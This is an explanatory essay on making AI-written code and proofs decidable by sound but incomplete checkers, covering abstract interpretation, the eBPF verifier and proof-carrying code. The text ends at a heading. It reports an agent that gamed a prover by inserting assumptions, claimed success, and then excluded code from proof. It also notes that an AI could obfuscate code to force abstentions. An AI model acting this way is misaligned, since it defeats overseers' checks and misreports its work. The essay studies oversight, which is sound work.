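# Designing AI outputs so that incomplete checkers, which may abstain, can verify them

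## What does it mean for a checker to be incomplete and to abstain?

A checker is a program that tests whether a piece of work meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers run checkers on software for safety-critical machines, and mathematicians run them on formal proofs. Many checkers never approve work that violates the statement, but often reach no verdict on work that satisfies it. AI systems now write more code, plans and proofs than people can read, and some of this work is beyond the skill of the people responsible for it. Could an AI system learn to write in forms that such a checker can decide, and would that help people oversee it better?

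The shortage of human attention is easiest to see in software, because software development leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Successive AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, had together raised the number of code changes by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 people, which a vendor of AI review tools sponsored, so its figures are rough. In it, 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery, and only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's own programming tool,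 Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) explains that the team now looks for the least human review time that does not raise incidents or reversals.

More reviewers would not fully settle the matter, because code in cryptography and network protocols can pass review and still compute the wrong thing (Philipp, 2026, *The Prover Is the Judge*).

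### Three verdicts on one program

A specification is a precise statement of what an output must satisfy, for instance "this program never divides by zero". Given an output and a specification, a checker either accepts the output, refutes it by showing that it breaks the specification, or abstains, which leaves open whether the output is correct.

A small loop, adapted from Monniaux (2023), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, can draw all three verdicts:

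```
i = 0
repeat forever:
    if a signal arrives:
        i = i + 1
        if i > 42: i = 0
```

The counter climbs to 42 and returns to 0. Suppose the checker has two parts. One computes a range that is certain to contain every value of `i` (a simple case of abstract interpretation, which tracks approximate sets of values instead of exact ones). The other runs the program on trial inputs for a limited number of steps. The range starts as 0 to 0, then grows to 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. The textbook method then jumps to "0 or more, with no upper limit", because it might otherwise keep widening the range for a very long time.

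- *Specification: at the end of every pass, `i` is at least 0.* The range "0 or more" settles this, and the checker accepts.
- *Specification: at the end of every pass, `i` is below 40.* A trial run with forty signals brings `i` to 40, and the checker refutes.
- *Specification: at the end of every pass, `i` is below 1000.* This is true, since `i` never passes 42. But the range has no upper limit, so it proves nothing, and no trial run will ever turn up a violation. The checker abstains.

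*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a study of training a model on formally checked code, defines soundness and completeness as relations between sets. For a given specification, let *Y* be the set of programs that satisfy it and *Z* the set of programs that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if *Z* ⊆ *Y*, meaning it accepts only programs that satisfy the specification, and complete if *Y* ⊆ *Z*, meaning it accepts all of them. The checker in the example is sound but incomplete.

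Soundness by itself is cheap. University of Washington lecture slides set students the exercise of finding a trivial way to get it, and a checker that abstains on everything will do. What makes a sound checker useful is its coverage, the share of correct outputs that it accepts. Coverage differs from the acceptance rate, which is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the checker accepts. For a sound checker the two stand in a simple relation:

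acceptance rate = coverage × share of outputs that are correct

If 80 of 100 programs are correct and a sound checker accepts 48, its coverage is 60% of the correct programs and its acceptance rate is 48% of all programs. An AI system can raise the acceptance rate by making fewer mistakes or by writing correct programs in a form the checker accepts more often, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

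### What a rejection leaves open

Many tools do not report three verdicts. Wilf and colleagues work with a checker for Rust programs that returns 1 when it proves that a program meets its specification and 0 otherwise. A 0 can mean that the program is wrong or that it is right but unproved, so it often gives no information about correctness.

When a checker abstains, the people and agents using it have to work out why. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal analysis, and a tool called GNATprove tried to prove it. When GNATprove left a check unproved, the agent had five possible diagnoses. The code might contain a real bug, the only one of the five that is a fault in what the program does. The code might lack a contract (a stated condition on what a routine receives and returns) or a statement of which data a routine leaves unchanged.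 Its loop invariant, a fact that should hold on every pass through a loop, might be too weak. Or the prover might have reached its limit.

Better reporting would remove some of the confusion. Participants at a 2025 research seminar listed several things a tool should explain, including whether a finding is definite or only possible (*Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, edited by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues). They thought high-quality tools already did this well, but that explaining why the tool reported the finding was much harder.

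A clean report from a bug-finding tool is an abstention, though it is easy to mistake for acceptance. These tools report suspicious code but do not establish that the rest is safe. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to prove that particular vulnerabilities in AI-written code were exploitable. Six industry tools together missed 97.8% of the proven vulnerabilities.

### Why no checker decides everything

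Better engineering can shrink the set of correct programs on which a checker abstains, but Rice's theorem makes it impossible to empty that set. In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always finish with a correct yes or no about a non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does and not on how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

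*Program Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides, uses division by zero to sketch why a perfect checker can be impossible. Imagine a checker that could always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. For any program *P* that contains no division, we could build a new program that runs *P* and then divides 1 by 0. The new program divides by zero exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever on "finishes" and stopping on "runs forever".

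Letting a checker abstain does not remove this limit. A checker that always finished, was sound and accepted every correct program would be a perfect checker, because any program it didn't accept would have to be wrong. So a sound checker that always finishes must fail to accept infinitely many correct programs, since a designer could otherwise list the exceptions by hand. Cousot and Cousot, who founded the field of abstract interpretation, conclude in *Abstract Interpretation* that every tool their theory yields likewise fails on infinitely many programs. They count unsound answers, runs that never end and calls for human help as failures, among other things, and a designer can choose which form the failure takes.

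Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so someone may still settle the question for any particular one. Narrower questions can also have exact answers. Monniaux describes an analysis of which memory accesses a processor's cache will serve, which is exact for a simplified model that ignores the program's data. Following the data precisely would make the question undecidable again. A proof checker can always decide whether a given derivation obeys the rules at each step, but a faulty derivation leaves open whether the statement it was meant to prove is true. Rice's theorem also doesn't fix a checker's coverage of the programs that people or AI systems actually write. That coverage has to be measured, and can possibly be changed.

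### Giving up completeness

Designers of tools that certify code mostly keep soundness and give up completeness, because a wrong acceptance looks the same as a correct one. An abstention is visible, so somebody can respond by rewriting the code, supplying more information or reading the code by hand.

Wrong acceptances are more likely when the author is an AI, because training and repeated attempts select for whatever the checker accepts. Early in Philipp's project, the agent could not prove some steps in its code for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard, so it inserted commands that made GNATprove assume those steps and reported success. After a human reviewer caught this and Philipp banned it, the agent excluded sections of code from proof altogether. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has a legitimate reason to be excluded.

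Testing has the opposite trade-off. If the tests are right, every correct program passes, so a test suite is complete, but wrong programs can pass too. In a minimal example from Wilf and colleagues, a program is supposed to detect prime numbers, and the only test checks that it counts 3 as prime, so `return n == 3` passes. Philipp encountered a less artificial case. An agent wrote an encoding routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and it passed the official tests for the smallest version. Strictly, a test run can only refute a program or abstain, and testing becomes unsound when someone counts a pass as an acceptance.

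GNATprove had not flagged that routine either. It had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified the encoding. Something similar happened with SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys, but every proof succeeded, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent implementation. An acceptance is only as reliable as the specification behind it and the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the acceptance to be valid, including the checker's own code and the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions. According to Smaragdakis (2016), analyses proved sound for a restricted language are typically unsound for the full language.

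In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues argue that soundness should be weighed against computing time and the time of users, who may be overwhelmed by false alarms (warnings about code that is in fact correct). They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every field, as C and C++, with deliberately unsound type systems, came before Java. They expected sound tools to win where a single missed bug could be catastrophic, or where soundness took little extra effort. Their argument is good for software that people write by hand, but it is somewhat weaker if an AI system can do the extra work that a sound tool requires.

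The word "sound" has more than one meaning. Xie and colleagues note that builders of bug-finders use it for a tool that detects every error of a certain class. Smaragdakis points out that for tools that watch a program run, it usually means that every warning is about a real bug. In Smaragdakis's account, both uses mean that the tool's claims are true, but they differ in what is claimed. Acceptance by a checker is a claim that the specification holds. So if a bug-finder's silence counts as acceptance, missing no bugs is the same as accepting no wrong programs. "Coverage" is also ambiguous. In selective prediction, the theory of systems that answer some cases and decline the rest, it means the acceptance rate.

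### Exact checkers and learned ones

Program analysers and proof checkers are exact, in that a mathematical argument links each acceptance to the specification and errors can enter only through the trusted base. A learned checker is a trained model that judges outputs, and its soundness is statistical. Its developers measure how often it errs on a sample and have to assume that later outputs will resemble that sample.

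*Broken by Default* reports one such measurement, with Z3's proofs as the answer key. Models reviewing their own vulnerable programs missed the flaw in 19 of 89 cases. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's account of his own logs, paddo (2026) counts 51 reviews by a second model of changes that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. One developer's logs are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a model can miss many serious bugs in changes it approves.

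With error rates like these, the share of accepted programs that are bad also depends on how often the author writes bad programs. Suppose that a learned checker accepts every good program and one bad program in five. If half the incoming programs are bad, one accepted program in six is bad. If nine in ten are bad, almost two in three accepted programs are bad. With a sound exact checker, no accepted programs are bad in either case.

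An abstaining checker also differs from a model that declines to answer. A model that declines, because of its training or its confidence, produces nothing to check. A checker abstains when its method is too limited to reach a verdict on an existing output. Even if a model wrote the counter loop above with complete and justified confidence, the checker would still have no verdict on the bound of 1000.

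### Changing the output instead of the checker

One response to abstention is to build a stronger checker, which takes effort and may enlarge the trusted base. The alternative is to leave the checker as it is and change what the AI writes. Wilf and colleagues describe the annotations in verified code as converting a correct program that the checker does not accept into one that it does. Xie and colleagues found it striking that a small amount of added information can reduce an undecidable problem to one that a tool solves in time proportional to the program's length, but they worried that programmers resent having to add it.

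Ferrara and colleagues record a related proposal that an analyser should show programmers where it loses precision, to encourage them to write code it can analyse precisely. The participants thought such code would probably also be easier for people to understand, though they had not tested this. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that the agent send a formal proof with its code. A person would then read a specification of perhaps 25 lines instead of auditing 5,000 lines of code.

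Adding one line to the counter loop, stating that `i` always lies between 0 and 42, is enough for the checker to accept it. The checker no longer has to find a range itself. It confirms that the starting value is in the stated range, that a pass through the loop from any value in the range ends inside it, and that every number in the range is below 1000. The program runs exactly as before. If the added line were false, one of the first two checks would fail, so the result does not depend on trusting whoever wrote it.

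## Why can a checker decide one version of a program and not another?

The extra line in the counter loop left the program's behaviour alone and still turned an abstention into an acceptance. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020), give a plainer case, with no added line at all:

```
One-step loop:          Two-step loop:
x = 10                  x = 10
while x > 0:            while x > 1:
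    x = x - 1               x = x - 2
```

Both loops end with `x` at 0. An analyser that tracks intervals can prove this for the one-step loop. For the two-step loop, it can only prove that `x` ends somewhere from 0 to 1.

### Following intervals through a loop

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of values that a variable can have at some point in a program with a simpler description that is certain to include them all. In interval analysis the description is a lowest and a highest value, so [2, 6] stands for every whole number from 2 to 6. The analyser has a rule for each kind of step:

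- An assignment such as `x = x - 2` moves both ends of the interval down by 2.
- A test such as `x > 1` cuts off the part of the interval that fails it.
- Where two routes through the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both incoming intervals.
- In a loop, the analyser repeats these steps until another pass adds nothing.

No rule drops a value that can occur, so any property that holds for every value in the interval holds for every run. But the rules can add values that never occur.

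In the two-step loop, the interval at the top of the loop starts as [10, 10]. Subtracting 2 gives [8, 8], and the smallest interval that contains both is [8, 10]. Further passes give [6, 10], [4, 10], [2, 10] and [0, 10]. On the next pass, the test `x > 1` cuts [0, 10] down to [2, 10], and the subtraction gives [0, 8]. This is already inside [0, 10], so the analyser stops. The program leaves the loop when `x` is at most 1, so the interval after the loop is [0, 1].

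The interval for `x` in the one-step loop also grows to [0, 10], one number at a time. But the program leaves the loop when `x` is at most 0, which narrows the interval to [0, 0].

| | One-step loop | Two-step loop |
|---|---|---|
| Values at the top of the loop | 0, 1, 2, … 10 | 0, 2, 4, … 10 |
| Interval at the top of the loop | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| Condition for leaving | `x` ≤ 0 | `x` ≤ 1 |
| Interval at the end | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |

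A checker built on this analysis accepts the specification "`x` ends at 0" for the one-step loop but abstains on the two-step loop, even though the two loops do the same thing. It accepts "`x` ends below 5" for both. Bruni and colleagues add a third loop, which starts at −9 and adds 2 while `x` is negative. This loop ends at 1 rather than 0, but the analysis gives it the same final interval as the two-step loop, [0, 1].

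### Where the precision goes

Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), trace this kind of loss to holes in the set of values. In the two-step loop, `x` is never 1, but any interval that contains 0 and 2 must also contain 1. This extra value causes a problem only when the program tests `x` right next to the hole, because the interval still includes 1 after the test. In the one-step loop, the values of `x` have no holes.

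They call an analysis complete for a program if it loses nothing on it. This is a narrower idea than a complete checker, so "precise" is a safer word here. Write α(*S*) for the smallest interval that contains a set of values *S*, *P*(*S*) for the values that a program *P* can produce from *S*, and *P*ᴬ for the analyser's version of *P*. The analysis is precise on *P* if, for every *S*,

α(*P*(*S*)) = *P*ᴬ(α(*S*))

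An analysis is precise on a program when running the program and then taking the interval gives the same answer as taking the interval first and then analysing. The analysis is not precise on the two-step loop, because running first gives [0, 0] and taking the interval first gives [0, 1]. If the analysis is precise on a program and an interval can express the specification exactly, then every alarm is real, so a program the checker fails to accept violates its specification.

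It is hard to tell by reading a program whether the analysis will be precise on it. Every part of the two-step loop looks harmless, since intervals handle the subtraction exactly and can express both `x > 1` and `x ≤ 1`. The analysis can also lose precision on programs without loops. Giacobazzi and colleagues compare two ways of computing a product, using an analysis that records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. With `y = 2` and `z = 3`, the assignment `x = y * z` multiplies two positive numbers, so the analysis proves that `x` is positive. The assignment `x = y * (z - 1) + y` gives the same number, but a positive number minus 1 might be zero, so the analysis can conclude nothing about `x`.

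The counter loop lost precision for another reason. The analyser's jump to "0 or more", known as widening, went past the interval [0, 42], which would have proved the bound of 1000. Monniaux points out that, oddly, the proof can therefore succeed with less information about the starting value. If the counter may start anywhere from 0 to 42, instead of exactly at 0, the analysis starts with [0, 42], finds that a pass through the loop adds no new values, and proves the bound. In another of his examples, a program gains a variable that only counts how often something happens to an existing one. An analysis that tracks relations between the two variables then loses an upper limit on the existing variable that an analysis using only intervals could find.

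Monniaux worries that such verdicts surprise the people who use the tools. They would also be awkward feedback for a model that learns by trial and error, because an edit that doesn't affect correctness can flip the result in either direction.

### What the theorems rule out

Bruni and colleagues proved that a better abstraction could not remove this dependence on form. They divide all the programs that compute the same function as a given program into two groups. The *completeness clique* holds the versions on which the analysis is precise, and the *incompleteness clique* holds the rest. For intervals, the one-step loop belongs to the first group and the two-step loop to the second.

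Their main theorem states that every non-trivial abstraction gives different results for some pair of programs that compute the same function. The only two trivial abstractions are the one that keeps every set of values exactly and the one that always answers "anything is possible". The theorem needs three conditions that are usually assumed in program analysis. The abstraction must describe "no values at all" exactly, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given state fits a given description, and the best description of the result of each single expression or assignment must be computable.

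Making a program harder to analyse turns out to be easy. Bruni and colleagues start from `x = x + 1`, on which interval analysis is precise, and wrap it in two tests:

```
if x is 1 or 3:
    if x is neither 1 nor 3:
        y = 2; x = 0
    else:
        x = x + 1
else:
    x = x + 1
```

The line that sets `y` can never run. Suppose `x` starts as 1 or 3, and `y` as 0. The interval for `x` is [1, 3], which includes 2, so the inner test leaves [2, 2] and the analyser has to follow the impossible branch. It computes that `x` ends in [0, 4] and `y` in [0, 2], but `x` actually ends as 2 or 4 and `y` stays 0. The same trick works on any program, for any non-trivial abstraction that adds no information about variables a program does not use, and most standard abstractions meet this condition. Bruni and colleagues suggest using it to protect code against reverse engineering. An AI system could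 use it to keep a checker from reaching a verdict, though it could only make a sound checker abstain.

Making imprecise programs precise is harder. For infinitely many abstractions, no algorithm can turn every imprecise program into a precise one that computes the same function. The theorem covers abstractions that can describe "no values at all" exactly and have no endless series of ever larger descriptions. The proof relies on the fact that an analysis of this kind always finishes. A program that never finishes has no final values, and the analysis would report exactly that on a precise version of the program. So an algorithm that made every program precise, followed by the analysis, would decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The analysis of signs meets these conditions for any fixed set of variables, but unbounded intervals do not, since [0, 0], [0,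 1], [0, 2] and so on can grow forever.

The same argument shows that some functions have no precise version under such an analysis. An interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, is one example, because a precise version would again reveal which programs finish.

However, a checker usually doesn't need full precision. Full precision requires that the analysis lose nothing for any set of inputs, while a checker only has to decide one specification. For example, the analysis is imprecise on the two-step loop but can still prove that `x` ends below 5.

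Giacobazzi and colleagues proved that, for any non-trivial abstraction of the kind program analysers use, no procedure can list exactly the programs on which the analysis is precise, or exactly those on which it is imprecise. They responded with proof rules that establish precision for some programs, and they suggest that tools rank alarms lower for programs without such a proof.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, found that a smaller collection is possible. They fix one set of inputs and consider the programs on which the analysis is precise for those inputs. A covering (unrelated to a checker's coverage) is a collection of these programs that includes at least one for every function they compute. They prove that a procedure can list a covering if the abstraction is continuous (roughly, a computer can build up the description of a set from its finite parts) and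 membership in each description is decidable. In principle, a programmer could then use only the listed programs without losing any of these functions.

The result is of limited use for writing code because it leaves out the precision lost between one line and the next, which is the loss an author could avoid by writing the program differently. Carpenter and Giacobazzi treat a whole program as one step, so precision depends only on the function it computes, and the one-step and two-step loops count as the same.

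A trained model is an algorithm, so the impossibility results apply to it however long its training lasts. But like Rice's theorem, they do not limit how often it can succeed on the programs people actually request. A model that writes a countdown from scratch, for example, can choose the one-step loop. The theorems also do not establish how often a suitable version exists or how hard it is to find.

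### Winning acceptance with a run-time check

Carpenter and Giacobazzi build their covering by removing outputs that the intended inputs cannot produce. In one example, the intended inputs are 0 and 10, and the program returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on every other input. Neither intended input produces an output, but the analysis represents them as the interval [0, 10], which includes 7, so it must count 100 as a possible output. The rewritten program runs the original and returns its output only if an intended input could have produced it. Otherwise, it runs forever. This makes the analysis precise, but the program no longer returns 100 on input 7.

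Programmers use a milder form of this when they add a run-time check, a test that stops the program or takes a safe route if something is wrong. Suppose we add a last line to the two-step loop, "if `x` is not 0, stop with an error". After that line, the interval for `x` is [0, 0], so a checker can accept the specification "if the program finishes normally, `x` is 0". Since `x` is always 0 when the program reaches the test, the test never stops the program and adds only one comparison.

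With the same line, the checker also accepts the loop that ends at 1, but that program now stops with an error every time. Both acceptances are sound because the specification allows a program that never produces a result. To exclude such programs, the specification must also state when a result is required.

A run-time check, like the rest of the program, has to suit the abstraction. Suppose a program divides by `n`, and the analyser has computed the interval [−5, 5] for `n`. The test `n > 0` narrows the interval to [1, 5], which is enough to prove the division safe. The test `n ≠ 0` leaves it at [−5, 5], because an interval cannot omit a number in the middle.

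### Writing for the eBPF verifier

For years, Linux developers have written programs for a checker of this kind. eBPF lets users load programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as handling network traffic. An error in the kernel can crash the machine, so the kernel loads a program only if a built-in checker, the eBPF verifier, accepts it. The verifier is meant to be sound, though researchers keep finding bugs in it.

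*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier works. For each register, a slot that holds one number, the verifier keeps four intervals and a bit pattern. The intervals cover the full 64 bits and the lower 32 bits, each read with and without a sign. The pattern marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so 01x0 means 4 or 6. An interval and a bit pattern can each rule out numbers that the other allows. In the two-step loop, for example, the last bit of `x` is always 0, so if `x` is in [0, 1], it must be 0. The verifier follows each route through a program separately and rejects the program if this takes more than a million instructions. It also reports abstentions as rejections.

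Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes in which developers reworked a safe program because the verifier had rejected it. Two cases from elsewhere brought the total to 74. In 27 of these, developers split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 they steered the compiler towards instructions the verifier could handle, and in 15 they changed the code to help the verifier keep track of values. Nine were workarounds for bugs in the verifier, and in the remaining case developers rewrote standard functions for filling and copying memory.

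Some of these changes make a program less useful or its code harder to read. BMC, a program that speeds up the data store Memcached, was conceptually two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven. They also had to limit the size of the data it could handle, which made it somewhat less useful. (The kernel has since raised the limit on program size.) In Cilium, a widely used networking project, developers had merged two routes through the code to avoid repetition, and had to separate them again. Elsewhere in Cilium, they wrote a simple memory access in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it. These examples count against the guess from the 2025 seminar that analysable code is easier to read, at least for a checker whose requirements partly reflect its own implementation.

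Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, drops the verifier. Developers write in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler guarantees many of the same properties. Run-time checks, including a timer that stops programs that run too long, cover the rest. Jia and colleagues measured no meaningful loss of speed. But the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier, becomes part of the trusted base, and some faults now appear only while the program is running. When a check fails, Rex removes the program from the kernel, along with any others that share its data.

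#### How many rejections are false alarms?

Jia and colleagues looked only for safe programs, so their study cannot show what share of rejections are false alarms. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that share in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. From 936 reports on Stack Overflow, on GitHub and in the kernel's own tests, they reproduced 235 rejections with one version of the tools. They attribute 191 to errors in the program. In the other 44 (19%), they judge the source code correct and attribute the rejection to the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

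The 19% is a rough figure. Zheng and colleagues classified each case by where the repair was made, so a safe program that its developer rewrote to satisfy the verifier may count as an error in the program. The kernel's tests also include programs that are wrong on purpose. Even so, it would be a mistake to blame the checker for most rejections. In 22 cases, the program had at least one path on which it could read a network packet without first checking that the read stayed inside the packet, and in 19 it lacked a check for a null pointer. The fix in such cases is a run-time check that the program needed anyway.

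The verifier's messages do little to distinguish these cases. Almost half of the rejections returned only the general code for an invalid argument, and one common message had nine different causes. The message names the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the necessary fact may have been lost much earlier. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that uses the verifier's log to look for the point where that happened.

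They then gave three language models 75 rejected programs to repair, with either the raw log or bpfix's explanation. A repair succeeded only if the verifier accepted it and the program also passed separate tests of what it does. The stages at which repairs failed make it possible to work out how many the verifier accepted:

| Model | Input | Verifier accepted | Also passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
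| Qwen3.6 27B | raw log | 53 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | bpfix | 64 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | raw log | 64 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2 | bpfix | 69 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | raw log | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | bpfix | 22 | 8 |

These results are for a single attempt, and stronger models would probably do better. With a second attempt, Qwen3.6 27B had 30 successes with the raw log and 44 with bpfix.

The gap between the last two columns matters more for training than the totals do. With the raw log, more than half of the repairs that the verifier accepted from the two larger models were wrong because, although safe to load, they did not do what the program was meant to do. The verifier's specification covers only safety, so a model trained on its verdicts alone would earn the same reward for these repairs as for correct ones. Better explanations helped on both counts. For Qwen3.6 27B, the share of accepted repairs that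 were wrong fell from 58% to 41%.

#### Improving the checker instead

Vishwanathan and colleagues changed how the verifier handles impossible branches, like the one in Bruni and colleagues' wrapped program, so that developers would have less to work around. Suppose a register must hold 15, and the bit pattern records this, but the interval is only [0, 15]. On the branch where the register is at most 10, the interval shrinks to [0, 10] while the pattern still means 15. No number fits both, so the branch can never run. But the verifier had no way to represent "no possible value", so in cases like this it could keep checking the branch and reject the program for something it found there.

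Such branches can arise unintentionally from defensive tests and from compilers that copy one function into another. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs when a machine restarted, which cut off the network for a whole cluster.

The new version tests in a fixed number of steps whether any number fits all five descriptions. It relies mainly on a function that finds the next number after a given one that fits the bit pattern. For example, suppose the interval is [5, 11] and the bit pattern allows only 4 and 12. The number 5 does not fit the pattern, and the next number that does is 12, which is above the interval. No number fits both, so the verifier can skip the branch.

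Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote five safe programs that the old version rejected, and the new version accepts all five. Every verdict on 5,563 existing test configurations stayed the same, and checking took 1.48% longer on average. The unchanged verdicts are reassuring about soundness but are little evidence about coverage, because every valid program in those tests already passed, presumably after its developers had adapted it to the old verifier. Counting the safe programs that people abandoned or never submitted would be more informative, but few records of them exist.

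A better checker helps every program author, including people and models that have never learned how it behaves. But improving it adds code that must be trusted, which is why Vishwanathan and colleagues proved their jump function correct before it went into Linux. Other projects send a proof along with the program, so that the kernel has less analysis to do. Improvements also reach users slowly. Cilium's developers once had to rework a correct program to avoid a known verifier bug, because the fix had not reached every kernel version on which the program had to load. A model that learned to write for one version of the verifier could have the same problem with another.

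## What changes when the output comes with a proof?

The author of a program often knows a fact that the checker cannot find, such as the range from 0 to 42 in the counter loop. In proof-carrying code, the method Necula and Lee (1996) describe in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the author sends not just such a fact but a complete formal proof that the program is safe, and the checker only has to follow it.

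### Accepting code from a stranger

The method involves a producer, who writes the program, and a consumer, who wants to run it without trusting the producer.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer sends a program and a proof that it keeps to the policy.
3. The consumer's own software reads the program and derives a formula from it. If the formula is true, the program keeps to the policy. IMDEA Software, a research institute, calls this software the verification condition generator.
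4. A small checker confirms that a permitted rule justifies each step of the proof, and that the proof ends in that formula.

Suppose the program is a packet filter, which decides which network packets an application receives. A packet of `n` bytes has positions 0 to `n` − 1, and the policy forbids reading anywhere else. The filter contains these lines:

```
if n < 14: drop the packet
t = packet[12]
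```

The derived formula is "if `n` is at least 14, then 12 is at least 0 and less than `n`". The proof is that 12 is less than 14 and `n` is at least 14, so 12 is less than `n`.

Suppose an attacker changes the 12 in the program to 20 and leaves the proof alone. The consumer derives the formula from the program it received, so the formula now requires 20 to be less than `n`. That is false for a packet of 15 bytes, and sound rules cannot prove a false formula. The attacker may alter the program, the proof or both, but anything that passes the check obeys the policy. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the producer is honest, or on whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the proof.

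Like the eBPF verifier's specification, this policy covers only safety, so a filter that drops every packet would pass too.

### Finding a proof is the hard part

Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without run-time checks. These filters were faster than ones that used the Berkeley Packet Filter (the ancestor of eBPF), software fault isolation (which adds checks around memory accesses) or the safe language Modula-3. Some of that speed came from hand-tuning the assembly. The proofs made it safe to run the code without adding checks that would slow it down.

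Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the proving program needed no help, according to Lee (1996). That is thousands of times as long as checking the proof took. The program sometimes got stuck, mainly because it lacked a fact about arithmetic, which the programmer then had to supply. The system stored these facts and eventually handled most practical packet filters automatically.

A checker compares one step at a time with a fixed list of rules. A prover has to choose which rule to apply and to which formulas, and a bad choice may become apparent only many steps later. Loops make the search harder because the prover also has to find an invariant that might not be written anywhere in the program.

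If no proof arrives, or the proof fails, the consumer refuses the program. This refusal is an abstention, since the producer may have failed to find a proof that exists. Better provers can make such abstentions rarer, but some correct programs have no certificate (evidence that lets a simple checker confirm a property). Suppose that every program that takes no input and never divides by zero had a certificate that one sound checker would accept. Then we could run any program without input while trying every possible certificate in turn. Eventually the program would divide by zero or a certificate would pass. This would decide, for every such program, whether it ever divides by zero, which Rice's theorem rules out.

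### Proofs for what the eBPF verifier cannot see

The Linux eBPF verifier has to find its own argument that a program is safe, inside the kernel and under tight limits. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed using proofs supplied from outside. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the proofs were very large and the project ended. Two newer systems, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, keep the existing verifier and use a proof only where it can't establish safety on its own.

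Cai and colleagues give an example in which a program stores two records, one after the other, in a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```
used = write_first(buffer, 800)
if used < 0: stop
write_second(buffer + used, 800 - used)
```

Each function writes at most the number of bytes it is given, and the first returns how many it wrote. The second record starts at byte `used` and has at most 800 − `used` bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate interval for each value. It computes [0, 800] for both the start and the length, adds them to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program.

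With BCF, the verifier goes back over the instructions that produced the two values and records exact formulas for them. It then writes down what a violation would require:

0 ≤ `used` ≤ 800 and `used` + (800 − `used`) > 800

If no value of `used` satisfies both parts, the write is safe. The kernel pauses and passes this condition to cvc5, a solver for logical formulas that runs outside the kernel. cvc5 returns a proof that the condition is impossible, the kernel checks the proof, and the verifier continues with the new fact. The proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

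Small facts can need long proofs. The patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) describes a program that computes a number which can only be 0 or −134 and then tests whether it is −136. The test never succeeds, but the verifier cannot rule out that it might, so it follows the impossible branch, finds an instruction that reads an empty register, and rejects the program. The proof that the branch is impossible takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

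In Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler produces the certificates in advance. It runs a copy of the verifier, finds the places where the kernel will get stuck, and stores the certificates for them in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver. But the copy has to predict the kernel's conditions correctly, so a program that must load on many kernel versions may need different certificates for each.

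#### How many programs this rescues

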